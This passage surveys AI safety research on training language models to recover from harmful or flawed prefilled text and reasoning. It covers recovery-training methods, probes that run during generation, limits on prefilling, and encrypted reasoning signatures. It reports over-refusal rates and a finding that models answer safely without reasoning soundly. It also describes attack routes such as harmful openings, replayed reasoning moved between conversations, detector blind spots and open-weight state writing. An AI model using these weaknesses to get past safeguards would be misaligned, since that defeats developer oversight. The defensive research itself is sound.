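*AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), published a few days before RECAP, returned to supervised learning, using training examples that included both the error and the recovery. A stronger model inserted two passages into each of 1,000 existing traces. In the 800 traces for harmful requests, the first passage was a temptation, which starts to justify helping, and the second was a correction that rejects it. In the 200 traces for harmless requests, the first passage contained a decision to refuse, and the second reversed it because the request was fine. When the researchers changed the mix but kept the total at 1,000, more examples of the first kind reduced harmful answers and more of the second kind reduced over-refusal.

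AdvChain departs from the common recipe in one important respect. Its loss covers the whole trace, including the temptation. If $c_{1:k}$ is the original reasoning up to the insertion, $c_{\text{temp}}$ the temptation and $u$ everything after it, training maximises

$$\log \pi(c_{1:k} \mid x) + \log \pi(c_{\text{temp}} \mid x, c_{1:k}) + \log \pi(u \mid x, c_{1:k}, c_{\text{temp}}).$$

The middle term trains the model to produce reasoning that leads toward helping, and the last term trains it to stop, which the overall results suggest it usually does. But the traces may contain more harmful reasoning than before, which matters if anyone can read them or cut them off before the correction. An experiment that trained on the same examples without the middle term would show whether the model needs to be trained to produce this reasoning in order to learn the correction.

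The table gives results for a DeepSeek-trained Qwen with 7 billion parameters. The STAR-1 model was trained on 1,000 safe traces and the RealSafe-R1 model on 15,000, all without deliberate errors. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Test | Untrained | STAR-1 | RealSafe-R1 | AdvChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful answers | 45.1 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Altered reasoning supplied, harmful answers | 74.7 | 54.7 | 14.7 | 9.3 |
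| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 16.8 | 42.0 | 66.4 | 18.0 |

STAR-1, trained on a thousand flawless examples, did well on plain requests but gave a harmful answer more than half of the time after altered reasoning, so it had learned little about recovery. A model trained on fifteen thousand such examples did much better, but it refused two thirds of the harmless requests in XSTest. AdvChain's advantage in the second row may come partly from how the test was built. A stronger model made the 150 test cases in nearly the same way as the training examples, by inserting a turn towards compliance into safe reasoning. Scores in mathematics and programming stayed within about two points of the original models', with small losses in five of six comparisons.

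The two methods need different resources:

| | AdvChain | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 5,000, including 3,000 in mathematics |
| Text prepared in advance | Complete traces with error and correction | Flawed openings only |
| Responses generated during training | None | About 80,000 |
| Feedback | None | Reward models and an answer checker |
| Hardware | 8 consumer graphics cards | 32 or 64 data-centre GPUs |

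AdvChain takes far less compute to run, but it depends on a capable model to write convincing corrections. RECAP can use a weak model that reasons badly, but it also needs a reliable way to score answers.

Nobody has compared RECAP and AdvChain directly. Both teams trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. With unsafe reasoning supplied, RECAP's version gave harmful answers about 0.3% of the time and AdvChain's 8.7%, but the tests used different supplied texts and judges. RECAP's paper does compare its method with Backtracking, a 2024 method that uses supervised and preference training to teach a model to output a reset marker and start again. On the Llama model with unsafe reasoning supplied, Backtracking scored 67.5% safe, lower than the 79.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. This suggests that models learn to recover better by practising than by copying examples, but the result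 comes from one model, tested by the developers of a rival method.

### Is recovery a general skill?

If models learn a general habit of rechecking their reasoning, training on flawed traces should also help in mathematics. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) applied RECAP's idea to competition problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote a first step with exactly one error, either in calculation or in reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. Qwen3-4B then continued from that step and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

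| Training | Ordinary problems | Flawed first step supplied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean problems only | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors included | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors included | 38 | 23 |
| Both kinds of error included | 41 | 24 |

Clean training added ten points on ordinary problems and nothing after a flawed step. Including both kinds of error kept the ten points and added five more after a flawed step. This is the pattern one would expect if recovery were a separate skill that needs its own practice. But each test had only 100 problems. If the two samples are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between 24% and 19% is

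$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{100} + \frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{100}} \approx 0.058,$$

or 5.8 points, which is larger than the gain itself. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't support a strong conclusion.

Better evidence came in May 2026 from Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DenoiseRL*. They collected wrong solutions from a 1.5B model, supplied the beginnings to base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and excluded the supplied tokens from the update. They also adjusted the difficulty of each problem separately. If $\rho$ is the fraction of the wrong solution supplied and $a$ is the share of 16 attempts that reach the right answer, the next fraction is

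$$\rho' = \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75),$$

kept between 0 and 0.5. If all 16 attempts succeed, the model sees another 5% of the wrong solution next time. If only four succeed, it sees 10% less. This keeps each problem in the range where some attempts recover and others fail, which the worked example showed to be necessary for learning.

On five benchmarks run without supplied states, the trained models scored on average 1.9 to 2.6 points higher than models trained by the same algorithms from clean starts. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the same approach raised an agent's success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 79.9% to 88.1%. Practice at recovering helped even when nobody had tampered with the state, presumably because models also have to recover from their own mistakes. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, since the 4B model's responses during training were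 almost twice as long as with clean starts. *Pigeonholing* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on chat histories containing mistakes recovered better from later ones.

When Xu and colleagues supplied the beginnings of correct solutions from the same small model during training, the results were again worse than with clean training, and the 4B model averaged 36.6 instead of 39.6. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that partial solutions from other sources helped models learn hard problems. The difference is probably that a 1.5B model can solve only fairly easy problems, and a head start on those leaves the larger model little to learn.

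The recipe works in safety, mathematics and simple agent tasks when the model is trained and tested in the same area. These results don't show that recovery is a single skill that carries over between areas. RECAP's mathematical tests contained no supplied errors, so they can't show whether a model that learned to abandon unsafe reasoning also got better at abandoning wrong calculations. Neither mathematical study tested safety. Transfer may be limited because, as noted earlier, checking each step does not expose a harmful plan. Training a model only on flawed mathematics and then testing it with unsafe reasoning would settle whether recovery transfers from mathematics to safety. This would take little new work, since the training data and tests already exist.

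## How far recovery training reaches beyond the states it used

Recovery training works in states like the ones it starts from, but a developer can't train on every state that someone might supply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{50} = 10^{250}$ possible openings of 50 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $10^{50}$ openings. By comparison, cutting Qi and colleagues' 256 harmful answers after 1 to 100 tokens gives at most 25,600.

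Developers train on a small number of starting states and rely on the model to generalise. Models do generalise to some extent, since those trained to recover from one writer's harmful text also recovered from another's. Harder tests put the harmful text in a different part of the reply than in training, make it longer, or use a different kind of reasoning.

### From openings to later positions

In June 2026, Lyu and colleagues also tested whether training on harmful openings protects the rest of a reply. They cut off a refusal at a random point, added the beginning of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B failed more than 75% of the time.

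The researchers then trained three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Qi and colleagues' 256 harmful requests, mixed with harmless instructions. One learned to refuse from the start of the reply, another after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and the third after the same 50 tokens had interrupted a refusal. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI in percent, averaged over three training runs.

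| Harmful text in the test | Trained from the start | Trained on openings | Trained on later positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, 25 tokens | 75.3 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Opening, 50 tokens | 80.4 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Opening, 75 tokens | 81.6 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Opening, 100 tokens | 84.3 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Later span, 25 tokens | 76.6 | 18.4 | 2.7 |
| Later span, 50 tokens | 80.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 |
| Later span, 75 tokens | 83.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 |
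| Later span, 100 tokens | 85.8 | 34.3 | 5.9 |

Training on openings also reduced failures on later spans, but many more remained there than on openings. Training on later positions carried over to openings almost completely, perhaps because those positions were chosen at random and some were close to the start. Both recovery-trained versions were trained on spans of exactly 50 harmful tokens, and their failures on openings roughly doubled when the test used 100.

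The training on later positions searches for a weak point in each refusal. The software inserts the harmful text at each of 32 random places in the refusal. For each place, it compares how likely the model is to continue the harmful answer with how likely it is to start refusing again, using whichever of four short refusal phrases is most likely under the model. It then trains the model on the place where continuing is most favored over refusing. The software repeats the search throughout training because the weak point can move as the model changes.

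The search finds the worst of 32 positions for one harmful text, which may be far from the worst possible state. Lyu and colleagues say an exact search is intractable. They didn't train a version on randomly chosen later positions, so most of the gain may come from using later positions at all, and little from the search.

After testing Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, the researchers repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Training on later positions again cut failures on later spans to about 10% or less. On Gemma, however, it left failure rates of 14–29% on openings, compared with 7–23% after training on openings. Training on one kind of state can evidently reduce protection in another.

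The scoring was also crude, since it only searched the first 50 tokens of each response for refusal phrases. In a separate test, an attack that appends an optimised string to the request succeeded 2.5% of the time against the version trained on later positions, compared with 34.5% against the original model. Any additional refusal training might have produced some of that drop.

### Restarting from the model's own failures

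Instead of choosing unsafe text in advance, a developer can collect it from the model during training. *Self-ReSET*, published in May 2026, describes a method of the same name that does this for reasoning traces:

1. **Detect.** The model answers a training prompt, and a second model, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels each token of its reasoning. Two consecutive warnings mark the reasoning as unsafe.
2. **Store.** The software cuts the trace at the first warning and saves the part up to that point in a buffer with room for 256 entries.
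3. **Restart.** The model continues from a saved trace 16 times. Reinforcement learning rewards safe answers to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.
4. **Discard.** When the buffer is full, new entries replace the oldest, which reflect mistakes that the current model may no longer make.

Like DAgger, the method trains the learner in states it reaches itself. If the buffer is empty, training uses ordinary prompts. The software doesn't save new failures from restarted traces, because errors could then compound.

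The researchers trained three models on 3,000 plain requests, half of them harmful, and tested them on four sets of disguised harmful requests. They also started the models' reasoning with unsafe traces that the models had generated for requests in one of these sets, WildJailbreak. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, except for XSTest, where it gives the percentage of harmless requests answered. The scores for disguised requests are averages over the four sets.

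| Model | Training | Disguised requests | 50 unsafe tokens supplied | Whole unsafe trace supplied | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 7B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.9 | 31.3 | 11.5 | 95.2 |
| | RECAP | 78.3 | 38.9 | 14.5 | 94.0 |
| | Self-ReSET | 90.6 | 74.8 | 39.7 | 96.4 |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama, 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 52.8 | 22.0 | 91.2 |
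| | RECAP | 91.1 | 72.4 | 40.7 | 94.4 |
| | Self-ReSET | 94.4 | 82.1 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 81.6 | 56.6 | 40.6 | 98.5 |
| | RECAP | 80.2 | 60.4 | 40.6 | 96.2 |
| | Self-ReSET | 91.9 | 87.7 | 81.1 | 96.4 |

Self-ReSET beat RECAP on disguised requests by about 12, 3 and 12 percentage points on the three models. It did not make the models noticeably more cautious. They had answered 91.2%, 96.4% and 98.8% of the XSTest requests before training, and only Qwen3-8B became slightly less helpful afterwards.

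Self-ReSET beat RECAP by 12 points on the DeepSeek-trained 7B Qwen, even though RECAP trained that model on its own earlier unsafe reasoning. The researchers had to rebuild RECAP themselves and took all its unsafe reasoning from this Qwen. The gap on this model therefore does not seem to come from learning from its own mistakes rather than another model's. It may come from keeping the failures up to date, or from cutting each trace where it first turns unsafe rather than at a fixed length. Freezing the buffer early in training would help to separate these two explanations.

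Recovery still became harder as the unsafe reasoning got longer. The 7B Qwen's score fell from 74.8% to 39.7%, so the paper's description of Self-ReSET's recovery as stable across lengths fits Qwen3-8B but not the 7B model. Self-ReSET trains from the point where reasoning first becomes unsafe, so long stretches of unsafe reasoning may be unfamiliar to the model even if it wrote them.

RECAP's scores here are also far below the 98% or more reported in its own paper. The paper's test used plain requests and another model's reasoning, while this one used disguised requests and the models' own reasoning. Recovery rates can evidently be near 100% on one set of supplied states and below 50% on another.

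The hardest test used attack prompts built from DeepSeek-R1 reasoning, in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. The 7B Qwen model responded safely to 23.5% of these prompts with Self-ReSET and 2% with RECAP. The Llama model responded safely to 37% with Self-ReSET and 10.5% with RECAP. Training a model to recover from its own failures therefore also helped with unfamiliar reasoning, but most of these attacks still worked.

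The detector also limits coverage. The researchers checked it on 2,935 partial traces, using GPT-4o's judgement as the reference. About 94% of its warnings were correct, but it missed 904 unsafe traces, roughly a third of the total. If it consistently misses some kind of unsafe reasoning, the buffer will rarely contain examples of that kind.

A model can give a safe answer even when its reasoning hasn't recovered. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* reports that, after being given unsafe reasoning, a model trained with RECAP's kind of reward answered safely 99.4% of the time, but its reasoning showed awareness of the harm only 57.8% of the time. Rewarding that awareness instead raised it to 71.6% and lowered safe answers to 93.3%. Self-ReSET also rewards only the answer, so it may leave a similar gap.

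### Training deeper into a failure

Training from later states could improve weak recovery late in a trace, but good examples to learn from are hard to find there. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra safety instructions. The more unsafe text the student had already written, the less often the teacher could steer the response back to safety.

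Training on more tokens therefore helped only up to a point. With Qwen3-1.7B, the average safety score on four benchmarks was 80.3% when training covered the first 32 tokens, 85.1% with 512 and 82.8% with 1,024. Extending the length only once the teacher could rescue at least 75% of responses gave a score of 86.1%. The differences are small, but they fit RECAP's logic that training needs starting states from which recovery is possible. A developer could start with shallow failures and move to deeper ones as the model improves.

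Experiments on math problems also suggest that improvement spreads gradually from the trained states. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, models were trained only on problems with partial solutions of certain lengths. They improved first at similar lengths, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems with no partial solution. Models trained only with very long partial solutions took much longer to improve on problems with none.

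Similarity of content mattered too. When the researchers placed another problem and its solution before the one to be solved, training improved performance on both if they shared a strategy, but not if they were unrelated. The solutions were correct, so the pattern may differ for harmful text. Still, it suggests that developers should use training states of many lengths and topics.

### Likely states and possible states

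Most users will encounter states the model reaches on its own, so there is a good case for concentrating on them. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes safety training as making local corrections along the model's own trajectories. In its experiments, a model fine-tuned on responses it had generated in advance still did not learn much of a safety-prompted teacher's guidance. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents, in which an agent proposes repairs to its own failed runs and a verifier checks the repairs before training.

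Training on a model's own failures, though, leaves out states the model never produces, and an attacker or a handover from another model can still put it in those states. The gap also widens as training succeeds, because the model produces fewer failures to train on. In Self-ReSET, if the model stopped producing detectably unsafe reasoning, the buffer would be empty and training would return to ordinary prompts.

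A customer who fine-tunes a model after release may also give it failures that the developer's buffer never contained. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on code models, cites evidence that a small amount of harmful fine-tuning, or even fine-tuning on data that looks benign, can weaken safety behaviour.

Recovery training could cover more states if it mixed the model's current failures with text from other models, harmful spans at different positions, altered agent histories and ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts matter because RECAP did worse on disguised requests when every harmful training prompt came with supplied reasoning. *Reuse your FLOPs* used three problems with partial solutions for every problem without one.

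Simple arithmetic shows how much such a mixture could promise. Suppose a model's failure rate, averaged over the whole mixture, is $\epsilon$, and one kind of state makes up a share $w$ of it. If the model fails at rate $f$ on that kind, then $wf$ can't exceed $\epsilon$, so

$$f \le \frac{\epsilon}{w}.$$

If a model's average failure rate across the mixture is 1%, its failure rate is at most 2% on a kind of state that makes up half of the mixture, and at most 20% on a kind that makes up 5%. On a kind that makes up 1% or less, the model could fail every time. Adding more kinds of state therefore raises the limit for each unless the average failure rate also falls.

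The actual rates may be much lower than these limits, because training on one kind of state often helps with others. For states outside the mixture, there is no such limit, and developers depend entirely on generalisation. A mixture could reasonably cover handovers between models and familiar kinds of tampering, but developers could not rely on it to cover text that an attacker finds by searching for the trained model's remaining weaknesses, or harm that the detector and reward model miss.

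### Better use of ordinary safety data

A model can gain some protection against supplied openings without being trained to recover from them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed the order in which a model learns from pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They used direct preference optimization on three models whose safety training had been removed, so that any safe behaviour had to come from the experiment.

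The method first estimates how difficult each pair is. The untrained model answers the request, and software compares its answer with both responses in the pair. If the answer is closer to the safe response, the pair counts as easy. Training then has three stages of increasing difficulty and gradually adds harder pairs within each stage. Direct preference optimization measures changes against a reference copy of the model, and the researchers updated this copy after each stage.

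The test used 400 harmful requests, each with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer supplied. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 88.8 | 82.0 |
| Random order | 41.6 | 60.0 | 34.2 |
| Easy to hard, one stage | 36.3 | 59.3 | 26.8 |
| Full curriculum | 29.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 |

On Qwen3-8B, the full curriculum cut the failure rate from 60.0% to 23.5%, while sorting the examples alone hardly helped. The gain came from combining the sorting with gradually admitting harder pairs and updating the reference copy.

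Direct preference optimization already lowers the probability of harmful tokens partway through an unsafe response, so this result isn't clean evidence of generalisation to unvisited states. The curriculum increased the average fall in log-probability between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe response from 3.3 to 9.0. In natural logarithms, a fall of 9.0 makes a token about 8,000 times less likely. Some failures remained, and a model can avoid one harmful wording but still produce another.

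The side effects were small. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points, and the models refused at most about 1% of the harmless requests in XSTest. But five kinds of attack still succeeded against Qwen3-8B at an average rate of 31.2%. Kumar and colleagues also applied the method to the ordinary releases of the three models, which had their original safety training intact. Those results cover only plain requests, which the models already handled safely, so they don't show whether the curriculum adds protection against supplied openings.

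### What wider coverage costs

Over-refusal is the most familiar side effect, but papers report very different rates of it. Three papers use the safety dataset STAR-1 as a baseline with the same DeepSeek-trained 7B Qwen model. After training on STAR-1, the model refused 42% of XSTest requests in the AdvChain paper, 34% in *EOPSA* and 26% in *Self-ReSET*. A difference of a few points between methods therefore means little unless the same researchers tested both. Liu and colleagues found that their method raised this model's average refusal rate on two sets of harmless requests from 1.4% to 14.6%, while STAR-1 raised it to 29.2%.

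A less visible problem is that a model may also refuse to continue legitimate prefills. A novelist might ask a model to resume an interrupted chapter about a poisoning, or a moderator might supply the first lines of a report that quotes a threat. The training by Lyu and colleagues included harmless instructions, but it supplied text only with harmful requests, and the correct response was then always to refuse. A model could do well in that training by learning to refuse whenever its own turn contains unfamiliar text.

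RECAP reduces this risk by also supplying refusal reasoning for harmless prompts. Adding harmless openings that the model should continue would address the risk more directly. Ordinary over-refusal tests would probably miss the problem because they supply only a request. Lyu and colleagues report no results on harmless requests, with or without supplied text.

None of these methods guarantees safety in the worst case. Suppose training reduces failures to 1% of the openings an attacker might try, and that attempts succeed or fail independently. In the 115 attempts per request that Struppek and colleagues allowed, the chance of at least one success would be

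$$1 - 0.99^{115} \approx 0.69.$$

Bringing that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of less than about one in 11,400 per attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from each failed attempt could succeed more often than calculated here.

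## Checks during generation and limits on who can write the model's state

Instead of training on more states, developers can test the text for safety repeatedly as the model writes it, or stop outsiders from writing in the model's turn. Repeated testing works no matter who wrote the text, provided the test recognises harm. Blocking outsiders requires no judgement about content, but it only affects people who use the model through the developer's interface.

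### Asking the model again as it writes

The researchers behind *Any-Depth Alignment* made a safeguard out of the marker that opens an assistant turn, which had brought back refusals when they inserted it into harmful answers. They call the simpler version rethinking:

1. The model writes normally until it reaches a checkpoint, for example every 100 tokens.
2. The software copies the text so far and adds the marker to the copy.
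3. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
4. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the model carries on with the original.

If $x$ is the request, $y_{\le t}$ the answer so far and $m$ the marker, the model generates the test continuation $z$ from

$$z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}, m).$$

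The marker returns the model to the start of a turn, where safety training has taught it to refuse, but with part of the answer already in its context. This helps with disguised requests, whose purpose may become clear only from the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B's activations, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart immediately after the request but became steadily easier to separate at markers inserted later in the answer.

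### Reading the activations instead

The second version doesn't wait for the model to write a refusal. At each checkpoint, the software processes the marker and reads the model's internal activations there, a list of numbers $a_t$. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, converts them into a probability that the answer is harmful:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a_t + b)}}.$$

The software stops the answer if the probe classifies it as harmful. The researchers fitted $w$ and $b$ on 10,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless conversations, with a checkpoint every 25 tokens in the first 500 tokens of each answer. They did not change the model's own weights.

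The table compares both versions with three other checks on Gemma-2-9B. The first column of figures gives the range across four sets of harmful requests. The last two columns give false alarm rates, first the highest on any of seven ordinary benchmarks and then the rate on XSTest. Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe.

| Check | Stopped after 500 harmful tokens | False alarms, worst ordinary benchmark | False alarms, XSTest |
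|---|---|---|---|
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | 99.7–100% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model if its answer was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |

A version of Gemma-2 with the recovery training that Qi and colleagues proposed refused in only 47.0–61.3% of the same cases. On most of the other well-aligned models, rethinking restored refusals more than 95% of the time at every depth tested.

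The probe stayed close to 100% on every open model tested, even after 2,500 harmful tokens, five times the length of the answers it was fitted on. Recovery-trained models, by contrast, tended to fail more often when the harmful text was longer than in training. The probe was also tested on requests from different datasets than the conversations it was fitted on, so it had not merely learned to recognise particular requests.

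*Any-Depth Alignment* also reports tests with four established methods of disguising or altering harmful requests. Overall, more than half of these attacks on Gemma-2 succeeded without a check, compared with 2% with the probe. Recovery training gave little protection against some of the methods, one of which succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma-2 and 92% against the original. All four methods are older than the probe, and an attacker who knew about it could look for harmful text that it misses.

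### False alarms and computing cost

A long answer passes through many checkpoints, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. If each check wrongly stops a harmless answer with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.001$, a 3,500-token answer has a 3.4% chance of a false alarm if checks run every 100 tokens, and 13% if they run every 25. Checks on the same answer are not independent, so the true figures would probably be lower.

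The false-alarm rates in the table already count an answer as wrongly stopped if any check flagged it. But they come from benchmarks, many of which need only short answers, and from text the model wrote itself. They don't measure how often a check would interrupt a long crime novel or a harmless prefill about a violent subject. Gemma-2 also refused 14.0% of the XSTest requests without any check, so users would see more refusals than the table shows.

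The probe adds little time or memory because it reuses calculations the model has already made. With 8-billion-parameter models, each check took about 25 milliseconds and used 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the answer was. A guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds and used 938 megabytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens. That comparison assumes the guard model rereads the whole answer at every check. If it kept its intermediate results, it could avoid much of the delay but would still need the memory.

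Rethinking takes more computing because it generates up to 20 test tokens every 100 tokens, or up to 20% more text. In the tests with disguised requests, the checks were only 25 tokens apart, so it could generate up to 80% more. The software can generate the test tokens alongside the main answer, so users may not notice a delay, but the provider still pays for the extra computing.

Checking less often takes less compute but lets more harmful text through before the next check. A provider could avoid this by holding back each stretch of text until it passes, but the response would be slower.

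### When there is little safety training to reactivate

Rethinking can only restore refusals that a model has already learned to give at the start of a turn, which is probably why it worked less well on DeepSeek's model. The altered GPT model that wrote the harmful test answers complied with every request, so it would presumably comply again after an inserted marker.

The probe can still work when the model no longer refuses. After the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2 on harmful answers, the probe still stopped about 90% of harmful openings. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the probe stopped over 99% of openings with 100 harmful tokens. Recovery training was much more fragile. On openings of the same length, the recovery-trained version's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% after 50 steps on Alpaca.

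The researchers interpret the probe's success as evidence that aligned models have an "innate" sense of harm. But the probe learned what counts as harmful from 10,000 labelled examples, and a model might represent that information without any safety training. Fitting the same probe to a base model would help test this. If it worked equally well, developers could use it with models that have had little or no safety training. If it worked less well, the probe would depend on earlier safety training too.

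The researchers also suggest running the check just before an agent takes an action. This might catch an openly harmful action, but it would probably miss the payment to the supplier's obsolete account, because nothing in the text looks harmful.

### Closing the end of the model's turn

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, which means writing the start of Claude's answer, as a "powerful technique" for controlling what Claude writes. Anthropic confirms in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026) that outside users generally can't use prefills with Claude Opus 4.6 or any newer model. A request that ends with a prefill returns an error, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. Developers already couldn't use prefills with earlier models when they had turned on reasoning.

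Several of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, also reject forced tool use, where the developer requires the model to call a tool. On models that accept it, the response starts with the tool call, without any reasoning first. Forced tool use resembles a short prefill because the developer partly determines how the turn begins.

This limit blocks every unfinished opening, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas recovery training has to generalise to openings it did not cover. The limit could help a lot if newer models behave like Claude Sonnet 4, which refused far less often after an unfinished harmful opening than after the same text as a finished turn.

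The limit does not cover finished turns, which developers can still place earlier in a conversation. In Anthropic's automated audit, Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to harmful finished turns than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Training therefore still has to protect the model when a conversation contains such turns.

Most legitimate uses of prefill have a reasonable substitute. Instead of prefilling an opening brace, Anthropic recommends using structured outputs, which constrain the answer to a chosen format. Developers can ask the model to skip introductory phrases, and can delete any that still appear. They can also put reminders in the user's turn, or supply them through a tool, instead of inserting them in the assistant's turn.

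Exact continuation is harder to replace. If a novelist quotes an unfinished chapter in a user message, the model has to begin a new turn and may repeat or rephrase the last sentence instead of finishing it. Outside researchers also lose a direct way to test the newest models partway through an answer. For a capable model offered to the public, these drawbacks seem less serious than leaving open such a reliable way around refusals.

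### Hidden, encrypted and signed reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restrict access to their models' reasoning, but a model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task. If the company's server does not store the conversation, the developer's software has to keep the reasoning and send it back. The companies encrypt the reasoning so that developers can do this without reading it.

Anthropic returns either a summary of the reasoning or no readable text, along with a signature field that contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the developer sends these back, the server uses the signature field to check that Claude generated the reasoning and to recover the original. The server ignores any text that someone adds to a readable part that was returned empty.

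OpenAI does not return raw reasoning either. When it does not store a conversation, it gives the developer encrypted reasoning to send with later requests. A model can reuse reasoning only from models in its own family, and the service leaves out any incompatible reasoning.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted records of a model's reasoning that the service attaches to parts of the response. Gemini 3 models return an error if a function call (a request to use a tool) in the current turn is missing its signature, but the service does not enforce this for ordinary text or earlier turns. It also allows an exception for function calls that came from another model or the developer's own code, although Google strongly discourages inserting such calls.

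Encryption that detects changes makes it hard to forge a model's reasoning, but someone could still move genuine reasoning into a different conversation. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post from May 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI rejected altered reasoning but accepted unaltered reasoning moved to other conversations and accounts.

Anthropic has since tied each block of reasoning to a particular model and conversation, according to its *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. For Opus 5.5 and three other recent models, it applies the conversation check to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to every account. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and two other models, reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one.

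Anthropic's conversation check is meant to counter copying of Claude's reasoning, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives better function calling as the reason for Gemini 3's stricter rules. Protection against forged reasoning is partly a side effect of these measures, so they may leave gaps that matter for safety but not for their main purposes.

### Bad states from the developer's own systems

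A valid signature shows where reasoning came from, but not whether it is sound. If Claude reads a malicious web page and reasons from it, the reasoning still passes the check because Claude produced it. Anthropic therefore tells developers who remove injected text from a conversation to also remove all the reasoning that follows it.

Developers can also create bad states by accident. Their software might put a customer's words in the assistant's turn, or drop an important condition when shortening a conversation. If this changes text before a block of reasoning, Anthropic's check may return an error, or the developer can choose to continue without that reasoning. If the developer continues, the model still works from the altered conversation.

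Anthropic now offers to summarise long conversations itself and signs the summaries it returns. The signature can protect a summary from later changes, but it can't guarantee that the summary kept every detail that matters, such as the expiry date on the supplier's payment instruction. Integrity checks on an agent's memory have the same limit.

Some mixed histories are also intentional. Anthropic lets developers append a turn written by another company's model to a Claude conversation, as ordinary text and tool calls. Claude then continues from a finished turn that it did not write, which is the kind of handover that recovery training has to cover.

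### Models that anyone can download

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write any state they like. As *what is reasoning* explains, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models switch into reasoning by producing a sequence of tokens they learned to produce. Anyone who controls the input can write the same tokens and then add their own reasoning.

Checks during generation don't solve this problem either, because, as *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges, users who control the software can remove the checkpoints or change the model. Only protection in the weights remains, and that can be easily lost too. In Gemma-2, 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning undid most of the recovery training.

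A company that hosts an open-weight model can run a probe on its servers and refuse requests that contain an unfinished assistant turn. This would protect its customers from many accidental and malicious states. But an attacker, or a novelist who wants to finish a chapter, could still download the same model and run it elsewhere without these checks.

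## How to measure safety across supplied states

A developer who has added recovery training, checks during generation or limits on prefilling still needs to know how often the model fails. The failure rate depends on which states a tester supplies, and testers choose them in very different ways. It may also depend on whether the model can tell that it did not write the supplied text.

### Coverage, and three ways to count failures

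Coverage is the share of a stated set or distribution of states from which the model behaves safely. Let $D$ be the distribution, and let $f(s)$ be the probability that the model does something harmful when it continues from state $s$. Then

$$C(D) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[1 - f(s)\big],$$

and the average failure rate is $1 - C(D)$. A coverage figure means little unless the tester also describes $D$.

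An average doesn't show how the failures are spread. Suppose a tester supplies 20 openings for each of 100 harmful requests, and the model fails in 40 of the 2,000 trials. The average failure rate is 2%. If all 40 failures belong to two requests, the other 98 requests were safe with every opening. If they belong to 40 different requests, an attacker who tried all 20 openings would succeed on 40% of the requests. The worst failure per prompt separates these cases:

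$$W = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max_{s \in S_x} f(x, s),$$

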